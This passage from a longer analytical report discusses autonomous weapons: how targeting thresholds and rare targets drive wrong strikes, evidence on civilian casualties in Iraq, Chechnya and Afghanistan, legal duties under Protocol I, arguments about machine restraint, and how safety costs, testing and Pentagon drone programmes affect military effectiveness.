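Rivals without a common authority can still warn each other. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each to notify the other of an accidental launch and to try to destroy the weapon before it did damage. Frankel's design went further by making a missile's destruction visible to the country it was heading for, which might otherwise retaliate. This kind of safety feature works only if the enemy knows about it. However, such warnings take minutes, which may be fast enough for a missile that flies for half an hour but not for two swarms already exchanging fire.

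## Restraint and effectiveness

The limits that make a weapon safer can also make it fail to attack valid targets, even if no enemy exploits them. Restraint means limits built into a weapon that make it hold fire unless set conditions are met. A designer can require a minimum level of confidence before the weapon fires, confine it to a certain area and time, or forbid it to attack protected places and people, such as hospitals and people who are surrendering. The designer also decides whether the weapon, in doubtful cases, should hold fire or refer the decision to a person if there is time and a working link.

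### Choosing a threshold

A targeting program typically scores each object by how closely it resembles a lawful target, and the weapon attacks objects that score above a threshold. Some lorries and missile launchers look alike, so no threshold separates them perfectly. With a lower threshold, the weapon attacks more launchers but also more lorries.

Suppose a weapon searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. On a loose setting, it identifies 95% of the targets and mistakes 10% of the other 950 objects for targets, so on average it makes 47.5 correct strikes and 95 wrong ones. On a strict setting, it identifies 70% of the targets and mistakes 1% of the other objects for targets, so it averages 35 correct strikes and 9.5 wrong ones. The strict setting misses 12.5 more targets but avoids 85.5 wrong strikes, about seven for each additional target missed.

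Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the harm of a wrong strike (L) compares with the benefit of a correct one (G). As with fast decisions, an attack is worthwhile on average only above a break-even level:

required confidence = L ÷ (L + G)

If a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the weapon should fire only when it is at least 91% likely to be right. By that standard even the strict setting is too loose, because only 79% of its strikes are correct. No sensor can measure L and G, so someone has to decide how many destroyed launchers would justify one destroyed bus, and the answer may change if a launcher is about to fire.

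### Why rare targets lead to so many errors

The loose setting sounds accurate, since it classifies 95% of targets and 90% of everything else correctly. Yet two-thirds of its strikes are wrong, because there are 19 other objects for every target. The result changes greatly with the number of targets among the 1,000 objects:

| Lawful targets | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 correct, 50 wrong | 350 correct, 5 wrong |
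| 50 | 47.5 correct, 95 wrong | 35 correct, 9.5 wrong |
| 5 | 4.8 correct, 99.5 wrong | 3.5 correct, 10 wrong |

With only five targets, even the strict setting results in nearly three wrong strikes for each correct one. Patriot had the same problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

Rare targets also make a program's stated confidence misleading. Suppose engineers test a program on images in which half the objects are targets, and nine out of ten objects with a certain score turn out to be targets, so the program displays "90%" for that score. If other objects are 19 times as common as targets in the search area, there will be 19 other objects with that score for every nine targets, instead of one. The true figure is then 9 out of 28, or 32%. Unless the engineers corrected for this, a commander who sets the threshold at 90% would get much less safety than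 expected.

Limits on area and time help partly because they can raise the share of targets among the objects a weapon encounters. If good intelligence places 40 of the 50 targets in a quarter of the area, among 250 objects, a weapon confined to that quarter makes 38 correct strikes and 21 wrong ones on the loose setting. That is about ten fewer correct strikes and 74 fewer wrong ones than if it searched everywhere. If the intelligence is out of date, the limit may exclude most of the targets without excluding any civilians.

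### Better sensors and second looks

A better sensor moves the scores of targets and other objects further apart, so a designer can reduce both kinds of error. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, both settings in the example fit a single sensor that separates the groups' average scores by about 2.9 standard deviations. If engineers could increase that gap to four, the weapon could find 95% of the targets while mistaking 1% of the other objects for targets. It would then make 47.5 correct strikes, matching the loose setting, and 9.5 wrong ones, matching the strict setting.

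A second look can achieve almost as much with the original sensor. Suppose the weapon uses the loose setting twice and fires only if both looks identify a target. If errors on the two looks are independent, it finds 90% of the targets and misclassifies 1% of the rest, giving 45 correct strikes and 9.5 wrong ones. But a second look takes time, during which a launcher may fire or drive away. The errors are also rarely independent. For example, a tarpaulin that makes a lorry look like a launcher will probably do so from another angle. Using a different type of sensor for the second look, such as radar after a camera, is more likely to catch the mistake.

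### Civilian deaths and insurgent attacks

Whether restraint makes a force more likely to lose depends on how people react to wrong strikes as well as on how many targets the force misses. The best evidence comes from wars against insurgents, in which people fired the weapons, and it is mixed.

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro studied 104 districts of Iraq week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They combined a count of civilian deaths, drawn mostly from news reports, with records of about 169,000 insurgent attacks. Whether a stray bullet hits a person or a wall is largely luck, so after accounting for local conditions and political trends, they could treat changes in civilian deaths as roughly random.

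Attacks on the American-led Coalition rose after it killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians while attacking troops. In one analysis that compared districts with similar recent violence, each civilian the Coalition killed predicted 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 residents the following week. A typical incident killed two civilians, and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so one incident predicted about 0.9 extra attacks. The effect lasted two to five weeks.

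Condra and Shapiro think this happens because soldiers need residents to tell them where insurgents and bombs are, and residents become less willing to help a force that has killed their neighbours. Consistent with this, shootings and roadside bombings, which tips can prevent, increased, but long-range rocket and mortar fire did not. Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, later provided more direct evidence, finding that tips to the Coalition fell after it killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed civilians.

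The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Condra and Shapiro's main regression implies only 0.0027 extra attacks per 100,000 residents for each death, about a sixtieth of the estimate from matched districts. They found no effect in less urban districts. They also lacked detailed data on how many troops each district had or how aggressively those troops fought, and they measured attacks over a few weeks, not who was winning the war.

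Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found the opposite reaction in Chechnya. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery shelled villages from two bases. Gunners at one followed a doctrine of firing at random times to make movement dangerous, while drunk or careless soldiers did much of the firing at the other. Neither base seemed to choose villages based on the presence of insurgents, so Lyall could match 159 shellings with similar villages that the artillery had not hit and compare insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after.

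In the shelled villages, the average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50. In the others, it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the shelling:

(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51

Attacks fell by 24% and did not simply move to nearby villages. Residents may have blamed the insurgents for drawing fire and pressed them to stop, or the shelling may have disrupted the insurgents' supplies. Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks and saved the lives of about 71 soldiers and allied militiamen. It also killed at least 265 people, nearly four for each life saved on the Russian side.

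Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of a war from 90 days of data, and notes that Russia never tried to win over residents, which might have worked better. He also calls random violence against civilians abhorrent and says people rightly regard it as a war crime.

Both findings can be true because the Coalition depended on tips from people it was supposed to protect, while Russia relied on fear and had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey. Lyall's result shows that brutality does not always fail. Condra and Shapiro's result is more relevant to a designer choosing a threshold because it concerns accidental deaths during attacks on enemy fighters, the kind a weapon causes when it misclassifies a bus.

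### The 2009 restrictions in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, told his troops to limit air strikes on houses and other fire likely to kill civilians. He accepted that this would put soldiers at risk, but thought turning the population against them would be more dangerous. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009), an official announcement of the order, notes that Taliban fighters deliberately fired from places where civilians were in danger.

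The troops did harm fewer civilians. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) reports that the force killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before the order and 0.02 afterwards. Measuring harm per incident matters because fighting intensified that summer. But the study had no comparison group, and the rate began falling in late May, more than a month before the order. The written rules may have mattered less than the commander's emphasis on protecting civilians.

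It is harder to tell whether more soldiers died because of the rules. The Washington Times (2013) reported that American battlefield deaths in 2009 and 2010 rose faster than troop numbers, and that some analysts blamed the rules, which had reduced air and artillery support. It conceded that the link was hard to confirm, because American raids and Taliban bombings had also increased. Military spokesmen told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the losses came from the troop build-up and the push into Taliban areas.

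Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, looked for an effect of the restrictions on ground combat, where troops are most likely to need air support. The adjusted rate of troop deaths was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first restrictions, while the number of civilians the force killed had fallen by 69% by 2012. Kolenda had advised three of the force's commanders, so he was assessing a policy he had helped to shape. Comparing 2006 with 2012 also leaves out the disputed years in between, when troop deaths rose.

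Lower averages were little comfort to soldiers whose commanders had refused them support. Felter and Shapiro describe a platoon of US Army Rangers under fire from a thick-walled building, with one man badly wounded. The Rangers could not stop the shooting with their own weapons, so they asked a helicopter to fire a missile, but commanders refused and told them to withdraw. Restrictions that spared civilians in such buildings also protected the Taliban inside. Felter and Shapiro think this probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths that year, since insurgents caused most of those deaths.

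Some evidence suggests that restraint also has military benefits. In January 2010 a crowd in Helmand province, angered by a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, injured several US Marines with rocks and bricks. The Marines could lawfully have fired but did not. Over the following months their battalion was among the best in the country at finding hidden bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were. This is one anecdote, but it fits a military study from that April, which found that attacks on the NATO-led force increased for 14 weeks after it killed civilians.

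General David Petraeus, McChrystal's successor, revised the order in August 2010. He stopped junior commanders from adding their own restrictions, but also required troops to make sure no civilians were present before air and artillery strikes, except in self-defence. According to Kolenda, civilian deaths caused by foreign forces fell 41% between 2010 and 2012, while American deaths in ground combat per deployed soldier fell 22%. Changes in the fighting may explain part of both declines, but the figures suggest that a force can protect civilians better without losing more soldiers, at least if it removes restrictions that serve no purpose.

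The United States loosened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017. The Diplomat's *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020) reports that civilian deaths from international air strikes rose by about 330% between 2016 and 2019. The figure doesn't account for the number of strikes, so some of the increase may reflect more strikes rather than less care in each one. The Taliban won the war in 2021, after years of both tighter and looser rules. Felter and Shapiro had warned that even very careful troops would struggle to win support for a government that people considered corrupt.

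### Wars between states

The argument about tips applies much less to conventional war. Felter and Shapiro point out that civilian deaths do little to stop an army from massing firepower and seizing ground, and that armies fighting each other depend less on information from residents. Tips may still matter in occupied territory, and allies may withhold weapons from a state that kills many civilians, but both effects are less direct than when a villager reveals where a bomb is.

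Restraint also saves munitions, a military benefit that does not depend on goodwill. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so every wrong strike wastes one. On the loose setting, the weapons in the example use 142.5 munitions to destroy 47.5 targets, or three per target. On the strict setting, they use 44.5 to destroy 35, or about 1.3 per target. An army with only 45 munitions would destroy about 15 targets on the loose setting and 35 on the strict one. The loose setting destroys more targets only if the army has enough munitions or uses a gun that can keep firing. Wrong strikes can also hit friendly troops, which weakens the army directly.

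According to War on the Rocks' *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation?*, some critics think rules stricter than the law requires made sense against insurgents but would cause hesitation in a large war. They worry that this would get soldiers killed and lose the dominance needed to win. The article argues that large-scale fighting in crowded cities endangers more civilians, so it is a poor time to do only the minimum. Both points can be correct, since restraint in the same battle can put soldiers and victory at greater risk while protecting more civilians.

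Missed targets can also kill civilians. If each wrong strike in the example kills two people, the strict setting prevents 171 deaths. But it leaves 12.5 more launchers in action, and if each kills more than about 14 people, the strict setting leads to more deaths than it prevents. General Stephen Townsend used similar reasoning during the campaign against Islamic State. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) quotes him as saying in 2017 that the best way to end the suffering in Mosul and Raqqa was to win there quickly. His reasoning holds only if heavier fire shortens the battle enough to save more people than it kills.

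### What the law requires

A commander may not decide simply by adding up deaths in this way. The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties, which the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out in detail. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the three duties.

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish between civilians and military targets, and may never aim at civilians. They also may not bombard a town as if several separate military targets in it were a single one.
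- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- **Precaution:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify targets, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm.

Military advantage matters in proportionality, because a more valuable target can justify more incidental harm. It has some influence on precaution, because which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances of the battle. It is irrelevant to distinction, so the shelling of Chechen villages was unlawful regardless of how many attacks it prevented.

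The law sets no maximum error rate for a targeting program. An honest mistake is not necessarily a crime, and both settings in the example will produce errors. But a commander who knows beforehand that two out of three strikes will hit the wrong object can hardly claim to be distinguishing between civilians and military targets. The value of the 47.5 real targets cannot excuse the other 95 strikes, because proportionality covers incidental harm from an attack on a military target, not separate attacks on civilians. Protocol I also requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, so holding fire when in doubt is partly a legal duty as well as a design choice.

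### Whether machines can show more restraint than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do. Soldiers who wait to be sure of a target may die, so they have a strong reason to shoot first. A robot has no life to protect, and its designer can make it hold fire until it has confirmed the target, even if waiting means losing the robot.

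Felter and Shapiro retell a First World War case from the philosopher Michael Walzer. British soldiers clearing a French town had to decide whether to shout a warning before throwing grenades into a cellar. A warning would save any family inside, but would let any Germans there shoot first. Walzer thinks the soldiers had a duty to shout. A robot could shout, wait and even go down the stairs, risking only itself. Robots could therefore also change what the law requires, because a precaution too dangerous to expect of a soldier may be feasible for a machine.

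The argument holds only when the machine's own side risks nothing but the machine. An automatic gun on a ship protects the crew, so holding fire endangers them just as it would if a sailor were aiming. The robot's owner must also be willing to lose it. An army with few robots might program them to defend themselves, which would restore the incentive to shoot first.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller extends the case beyond self-protection. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger, whereas decades of psychology show how badly fear, tiredness and bias distort human judgment in combat. He thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. He is right about the comparison, but his prediction also requires machines to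 improve at tasks people find hard without failing at ones people find easy, such as recognising that a man with a rifle is guarding sheep.

This objection about context has lost some supporters. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that thought it impossible to program autonomous weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions on land. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he says that recent AI has changed his mind. He would have commanders give explicit weights to military gain, civilian harm and the reliability of intelligence, and have the weapon record how it applied them. Investigators could then examine the decision and hold the commander who chose the weights responsible. L and G in the threshold formula are simple weights of this kind. Investigators could learn from the record that a commander valued a launcher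 at one-tenth of a wrong strike, which is more than anyone can usually learn about a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire. But the record would not make the program's estimates correct, and Omand reports no trial in which a weapon made such judgments well.

Surrender is a particularly difficult case, because the law forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered and the signs of surrender are rare and varied. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 enemy soldiers are trying to surrender, and that a program recognises 90% of surrenders but also wrongly classifies 5% of the soldiers who are still fighting as surrendering. It spares nine people who have surrendered and about 50 who have not, and it attacks one who has. A designer is not allowed to switch the feature off to recover the 50 lost targets. Arkin's argument helps here, since a robot with nobody to protect can keep watching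 all 59 and wait for clearer signs.

Critics also say that machines cannot feel compassion. The law generally permits an attack on an enemy soldier who is asleep, but a person looking through the sights might decide not to shoot. A machine that followed only the law would fire, so it could obey the law better than soldiers do and still show less mercy. Heller replies that complying with the law doesn't require compassion, that anger and stress in combat do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad results. Designers could also forbid attacks on sleeping soldiers, but they can only write such rules for situations they foresee, while a soldier can show mercy in one that nobody expected.

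Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a person should make a new decision each time about whether to use lethal force, even if a machine would be more accurate. Heller answers that the machine doesn't decide anything, because the people who set its targeting rules have already chosen what it will attack. This identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't meet Heyns's demand for a new decision about each person.

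The objection that Heller finds most persuasive applies even if restraint works. Weapons that put fewer soldiers at risk and kill fewer civilians make war politically easier, so democratic governments may start wars more readily. If such weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but led states to fight three times as many, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Heller adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect on the decision to go to war, so he considers this an objection to modern warfare in general rather than to autonomy.

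## What safety adds to the price

A better sensor can let a weapon find more targets and make fewer wrong strikes, but an army has to buy one for every weapon. Safety also adds testing and training costs and can delay a weapon's entry into service. These costs may be hard to notice on an expensive missile, but they affect how many drones an army can buy when each sells for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

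### Drones and guidance modules

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each. The War Department's announcement, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, gives a target of about $3,000 for later orders. That is about 30% above the original target of $2,300, given in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

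Ukrainian drones are much cheaper than American ones. TechRadar prices a long-range model at $500, against $5,000 or more for an American-made Hornet. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) reported that a smaller drone with TFL-1, an onboard module that guides it on the final approach, cost 18,500 hryvnias, or about $448, in September 2025.

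The module's maker says the module adds about 10% to the price of a drone and multiplies successful strikes by two to four. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, calculated from similar figures that the cost of each successful strike falls by 40% to 70%. For example, a $400 drone that hits 20% of the time costs $2,000 per hit. A module that raises the price to $480 and the hit rate to 40% reduces the cost per hit to $1,200.

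These figures come from the seller, and Defence Matters noted in its report on the drone that nobody had published independent test data. The added price is also uncertain. The headline of UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* implies that the module accounts for $100 of the $448, which would mean it raises the drone's price by nearly 30%. Doubling the hit rate would still cut the cost per hit by about 36%.

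A module like this mainly serves victory. It makes a drone less likely to miss and hit something else, but it follows whatever the pilot marked, including a bus that the pilot mistook for a troop carrier. A sensor whose only job is to recognise buses and ambulances would add to the price without adding hits, so a buyer who looks only at cost per hit would leave it out. The Russian V2U is an autonomous attack drone built from commercial parts. Sheehan (2025), in *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*, thinks its commercial-grade imaging could lead it to misidentify people and objects, and cites a report that seven V2Us attacked a civilian area. The report does not establish whether the drones made a mistake or did what their operators wanted.

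The same safety equipment adds a much smaller percentage to the price of an expensive weapon. A $1,000 sensor adds 20% to the price of a $5,000 drone but only 0.1% to that of a $1 million missile. Cheap drones are attractive because they cost so much less than missiles. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* reports that defence officials worry about a "math problem", in which their forces fire expensive interceptors at far cheaper drones. An attack drone also destroys its sensor when it strikes, whereas an automatic gun can use one sensor for thousands of shots.

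### Testing, delay and training

Testing is largely a fixed cost, so its effect on the price depends on how many weapons it is spread over. A $20 million test campaign adds $20,000 to the price of each drone if 1,000 are made, but only $100 if 200,000 are made, so mass production should make thorough testing more affordable. But drone designs change quickly. The Pentagon plans a new competition roughly every six months. If each design needs its own $20 million campaign and 30,000 units of it are sold, testing adds $667 per drone, or 13% of a $5,000 price.

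*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone in the second competition. That is about 81 sorties per type, enough to expose common faults but not a wrong strike that happens once in 1,000 flights.

Delay is harder to price. If an enemy needs a year to learn to defeat a new drone, three extra months of testing would use up a quarter of the drone's useful life, and soldiers would spend those months without it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted the opposite risk in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon would take more chances in buying weapons so that troops would face less danger in battle.

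Testing is not the only cause of delay. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. GAO proposed requiring mature technology at the start. In a separate review, it recommended involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and using digital twins, detailed computer models of a weapon. Faults found early are usually quicker to fix, but the Pentagon's rules for its main purchasing routes largely omit these practices.

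Automation makes basic training cheaper. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that operators can learn to use Ukraine's AI-guided drones in about 30 minutes. IDGA, a defence events company, reports that about 100 military operators flew each type in the first American competition after two hours of training. Learning when to distrust the software takes longer, as Patriot crews found in 2003.

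The cost per drone of that extra training depends on how long operators survive. If training costs $2,000 per operator and each operator launches 50 drones, it adds $40 per drone, less than 1% of a $5,000 price. If the enemy kills operators after five launches on average, the training adds $400 per drone, or 8%.

### Why numbers matter

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model in 1916 of how numbers affect a battle. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let a and b be the rate at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units:

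rate at which A falls = b × B

rate at which B falls = a × A

It follows that a × A² − b × B² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, side A still has units left when side B has none. A force's strength is therefore its unit effectiveness times the square of its numbers:

strength = a × A²

Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units to absorb the enemy's fire.

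Suppose safety features add 20% to the price of each weapon and the budget is fixed. The army can then buy only 83% as many weapons (1 ÷ 1.2), and its strength falls to 69% of what it was (0.83²). To make up for this, each weapon has to be 1.44 times as effective (1.2²). If 83 of these weapons fight 100 enemy weapons and all are equally effective, the enemy wins with about 55 left.

Lanchester also described situations in which strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The results for several price increases are as follows:

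| Increase in price | Numbers the budget buys | Improvement needed, square law | Improvement needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 44% | 20% |
| 50% | 67% | 125% | 50% |

Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, set out when each law is supposed to apply. The square law describes direct fire, in which every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, and survivors move on to a new target after each kill. One linear law describes ancient hand-to-hand combat, in which extra soldiers wait behind those fighting. Another linear law covers indirect fire, such as shelling an area without seeing individual targets. A larger force fires more shells but also gives the enemy's shells more to hit, which cancels one of its two advantages.

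One-way attack drones do not fit the square law well, because each can destroy only one target. If the targets can't shoot back, the number destroyed is the number of drones times their success rate, so a 20% price increase requires a 20% higher success rate to destroy as many targets on the same budget. But defences can make small differences in number much more important. If a base can shoot down 80 drones before it runs out of interceptors, an attack by 100 gets 20 through, while an attack by 83, the number the same budget buys after the price increase, gets only three through.

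Data from real battles give little support to Lanchester's laws. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes an early study that found a reasonable fit for American casualties on Iwo Jima. Later studies were less favourable. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea did not match a single square-law battle. Three such battles in succession did fit their data, but so did three periods of constant casualties.

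*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily records of two of the largest battles of the Second World War and found that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently did better than the others. The Dupuy Institute (2016) counted nine independent tests that failed to establish the square law, and concluded that these tests had not really established the linear law either. The equations also leave out weather, mistakes, surprise and luck, which all affect who wins. The 44% figure is therefore a warning about how much numbers can matter, and it should not be used as a forecast for any particular weapon.

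### Opposing swarms

Clark and colleagues, whose underwater search simulations showed the value of communication, also simulated battles between two swarms. The attackers fly towards a valuable target, such as a ship, and steer around any defenders in their way. The defenders fly out to meet them. Every drone carries a weapon that can fire repeatedly, and aims at the nearest enemy. The researchers varied the numbers, rates of fire and weapon ranges on both sides, and looked for the number of defenders needed to stop the attack:

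defenders needed ∝ attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a 20% price increase leaves the defence with 83% of its drones, each one has to fire 1.2^(1/0.6), or about 1.36, times as fast to compensate. This 36% increase lies between the 20% required under the linear law and the 44% required under the square law.

Range can also substitute for numbers. In one of the study's examples, a defence facing 50 attackers can choose between two drones. One fires twice as fast as the other but has only two-thirds of its range. By the study's formula, the defence would need about 99 of the faster-firing drones or 83 of the longer-ranged ones. The longer-ranged type is the better buy if each drone costs no more than about 20% extra.

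Below a critical weapon range, buying more defenders can't realistically compensate for the shorter range. In the simulations, the attacking swarm abruptly became as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size, though elsewhere the paper puts the increase at 100 to 1,000 times. This is probably because attackers keep a certain distance from defenders as they fly past, so a defender whose range is shorter than that distance rarely gets a shot.

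A safety rule can shorten a weapon's effective range. Suppose a drone's gun reaches 300 metres, but its camera can distinguish friend from enemy only up to 100 metres. If the drone must identify its target before firing, its effective range is 100 metres. If the critical range is 150 metres, the defence fails under this rule, but a better camera could prevent that. Money spent on the camera may then improve both safety and effectiveness, while the same money spent on extra drones improves neither.

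The study did not simulate identification, and its results apply to one scenario with simple rules of movement. Different modelling choices can also change the results greatly. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) compares three models of a defence against 50 attackers. In the simplest, 21 defenders are enough, partly because destroyed defenders still drive attackers off course. The two models that correct this mistake require about 52 and 65 defenders. A planner who trusted the simplest model might wrongly conclude that the army had plenty of money for safety features.

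### What unsafe and unreliable weapons cost

A cheap weapon can be expensive to use if it often fails. In the first American drone competition, only 24% of the drones flew 10 km. At $5,000 per drone, each one that got that far cost about $21,000. The main problem was reliability, but an armed drone that comes down early can also endanger the troops who launched it. In the second competition, all 11 types tested at long range reached 15 km, and officials described the new drones as cheaper and more capable. Better engineering had improved the trade-off, at least between range and price.

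Accidents also cost money. Suppose a safety feature costs $1,000 per drone and cuts the number of drones that hit their own side from ten in 10,000 to one in 10,000. Fitting it to 10,000 drones costs $10 million and prevents nine accidents, at about $1.1 million each. The feature saves money if a typical accident destroys an aircraft, even without counting deaths, but not if it destroys an empty truck. Even then, the army may want the feature to protect soldiers and civilians.

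The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a documented case of such costs. They destroyed aircraft and killed airmen, and the approval rule that followed left the army with an expensive defence that it could barely use against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon also paid to develop the LOCAAS munition, then did not trust it enough to field it. In both cases, senior officers and officials restricted the weapon, rather than troops refusing to use it.

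In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) predicted that some of the military's autonomous systems would be "fielded yet rarely used". They found a serious gap in research on trust between people and machines, and most of the research programmes they examined did not mention safety or security. Soldiers can also trust a machine too much, so a safety budget has to pay both for making the machine fail less often and for evidence of when it fails.

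Correcting a fault after delivery is also costly. If a technician needs 30 minutes to repair each of 30,000 drones, the job takes 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. The army has to do without the drones or keep using them with the fault until the repairs are finished.

### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China's larger forces. It requested $500 million for the programme in the 2025 budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the programme had delivered only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. Responsible Statecraft contrasts this finding with officials' claims of success. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes a former director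 of the programme as saying "thousands more" were on contract when he left.

The shortfall had causes other than caution about safety. WJBC, a radio station relaying a Wall Street Journal report, lists software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays. The Pentagon has kept many details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from testing and how much from faults that testing revealed.

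Replicator moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in late 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* says the group received $225.9 million for 2026 and the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for 2027. The request combines spending on all uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance, so not all of it is new. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hegseth sought $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a special budget procedure.

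Deliveries have increased too. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* reports that US forces in the Middle East received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026. The separate Drone Dominance Program plans to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

While spending on autonomous weapons grew, the Pentagon shrank the office that independently checks whether new weapons work. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to approve test plans for major programmes and report the results. Hegseth's Department of Defense memo of May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. He called some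 of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. CBS News put the office's annual cost at roughly $377 million.

The $300 million saving is only about 0.6% of the request for uncrewed systems alone, though it would buy 60,000 attack drones at $5,000 each. The office oversees far more than drones, but even if the Pentagon charged the whole amount to uncrewed systems, they would need to be only about 1% more effective to make up for it under the square law.

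Officials also feared that the office's oversight would slow Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, and raise its cost. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites anonymous sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plan to oversee the project.

The cuts do not necessarily make weapons less safe. The armed services still run their own tests, and former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse without any effect on safety. GAO was more concerned. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that although the changes had streamlined some processes, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

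Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the audit's finding that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cuts and 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some of those dropped had finished testing or been cancelled. Its staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that an autonomous weapon must withstand. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for emerging technologies. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify any case of this.

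The office may not oversee cheap drones even when it has enough staff. The law requires it to oversee programmes that will cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. The Drone Dominance Program has a total budget of $1.1 billion, so its purchases fall well below the $3 billion threshold. The office can add smaller programmes to its list, but in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes using a faster purchasing route.

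In August 2026 two members of Congress demanded to know why the office had removed its public reports from its website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes them as saying that publication helps ensure that the Pentagon fixes dangerous faults. A Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to compile the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Security and safety conflict here, because a description of a weapon's faults helps both the people who must fix them and an enemy who wants to exploit them. Readers with a military access card can still see the reports, but voters and most outside experts cannot.

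## In what sense safety can be guaranteed

However much a state spends on testing, it cannot obtain a guarantee that an autonomous weapon will never do unintended harm. A promise of safety can mean any of three things:

1. **Absolute guarantee:** the harm will never happen.
2. **Rate guarantee:** the harm will happen less often than a stated rate, such as once in 10,000 missions.
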